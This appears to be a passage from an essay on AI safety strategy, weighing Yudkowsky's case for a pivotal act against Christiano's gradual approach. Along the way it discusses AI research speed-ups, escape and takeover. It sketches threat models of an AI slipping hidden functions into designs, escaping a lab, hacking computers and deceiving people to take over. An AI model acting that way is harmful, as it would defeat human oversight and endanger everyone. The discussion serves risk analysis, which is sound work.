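Even if competence in science and engineering doesn't carry over to AI research, an AI that is good at engineering but not at AI research could still be dangerous. Three of the five dangerous systems in point 3 of Yudkowsky's list need no AI research. The first is an AI that is smart enough to build a nanosystem and has permission to build one. An AI that used nanomachines to melt the world's GPUs would fit that description even if it knew nothing about neural networks.

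The second example is an AI that can invent a nanosystem, get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to put the ingredients together. In another, the AI can manipulate people and has some way of communicating with them. A specialist of Drexler's kind, kept ignorant of people and the internet, would be much less of a threat in these two ways. But it would still hand over designs for machines that could kill everyone if they contained a flaw or a hidden function. People could inspect the designs before building anything, but to be protected they would have to understand an invention they couldn't produce themselves.

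A defender of weak pivotal acts therefore needs an act for which the scientific ability isn't itself a weapon. For example, an AI good only at materials science might invent a seal that reveals any tampering with a chip, which would help governments check that nobody was training a forbidden model. Such an AI could plausibly be harmless. But the seal is useless until the governments agree to inspections, and the AI can't make them agree. Yudkowsky sees the same difficulty with Ngo's suggestion of monitoring. As the AI's contribution gets safer, people have to do more to stop other developers themselves.

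He had made the same point to Ngo by imagining aliens who promised humanity a safe superintelligence in exchange for a computer-checked proof of the ABC conjecture. In that case, the shallow theorem-prover he thought people might be able to build would be enough to save the world. In November 2026 people got a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is at least as impressive, and AI companies went on competing as before.

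### How much transfer, and how fast

Even if competence in science and engineering carries over to AI research, too little may carry over to make an AI dangerous. To become dangerous through AI research, an AI must be able to build a better AI without expert help, on computers it can access, before anyone stops it. This rules out a weak pivotal act only if it happens before the act is complete.

AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking how large this speed-up might be. If AI does half the work in no time and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes twice as fast. If AI does 90 per cent, it goes ten times as fast. But these calculations assume that people do the rest. An escaped AI that lacked the judgment to choose its own experiments might make no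 progress at all.

The speed of later progress depends on whether improvements get easier or harder to find. Suppose that an AI takes six months to double its research ability for the first time. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, will take 27 months in total if each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, and 13 years if each takes 20 per cent more. So if two AI nanotechnologists start with the same skill at AI research, one might become dangerous around the end of the period of three months to two years that Yudkowsky expects for a pivotal act, and the other long after it.

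Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. The AI Security Institute listed several things that could slow progress, including shortages of computing power and new training data, and models' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own.

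All these figures are for companies with huge numbers of chips and many expert staff. An AI nanotechnologist in a closed laboratory would have to escape and take over enough computers before it could do anything similar. It would need skill at hacking as well as AI research, and perhaps skill at deceiving people. These skills probably go together, because if the argument is right, one general ability lies behind them all. If they were independent, and each had an even chance of carrying over from chemistry, the AI would have all three only one time in eight.

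If a developer builds an AI nanotechnologist by training a general model further on chemistry, the calculation hardly depends on whether skill in chemistry carries over to AI research, because the system starts with whatever skill at AI research the general model had. It would be safe through weakness only if the further training removed much of that skill, and the developer has little reason to expect that.

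### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who led early alignment work at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks the search for a pivotal act is misguided. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that no single action has to be decisive, because well-behaved AIs can reduce the danger in many smaller ways. They can advance alignment research, produce convincing demonstrations of the risk, and use up opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow very quickly. For example, if ordinary AIs have already found and repaired most of the weaknesses in the world's computers, an escaped AI will have far fewer machines to take over.

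He also doubts that nanotechnology will arrive in an otherwise familiar world. He expects that by the time an AI could use it to overpower everyone, other AIs will have either transformed research and development or killed people in more mundane ways. He also finds the politics of a pivotal act alarming, because a company able to destroy every rival's GPUs could also dictate terms to governments, which would be right to regard it as a threat to their existence.

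If Christiano is right, it matters much less whether a lopsided machine is possible, because nobody would need a single AI powerful enough to stop everyone else. Developers could use a mixture of closely supervised AIs that are good at different things. It might even help if AIs became good at AI research early. If many companies had AIs looking for better training methods, those AIs would find the easy improvements first, and a hostile AI would have less to gain by searching in secret.

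Yudkowsky's list, written before Christiano's essay, already contains a reply. He says that helpful AIs, like a sponge, don't stop a careless developer. Using GPT-4 to improve public debate on Twitter would be cool, in his view, but it would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory. Even if somebody did stop Facebook, an open-source project might destroy the world a year later. He argues that restraint by the leading companies only postpones the problem unless progress in both chips and algorithms stops everywhere.

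The dispute depends largely on whether protection can spread faster than dangerous ability does. Suppose six developers could each destroy the world, and each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. The total risk is about 26 per cent a year. If the number of developers then doubles and better methods halve each one's risk, the total stays almost the same. Christiano's smaller measures have to cut each developer's risk faster than the number of developers grows, year after year, and they have to reach developers who aren't interested in them. Yudkowsky's alternative avoids this race, but it requires somebody to control a machine that he considers lethally dangerous, and to succeed on the first try.

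Christiano's expectations have since become more urgent. TheZvi reports that in November 2026 he predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Calling for a pause doesn't mean he accepts the case for a pivotal act, because people can agree to pause without an AI forcing them to. But gradual measures need time to work, and he now thinks there may be little left. In 2023, Yudkowsky had called for a worldwide ban on large training runs. The two still disagree about a good deal, but both now want people to stop the race themselves rather than wait for a harmless AI that could do it for them.
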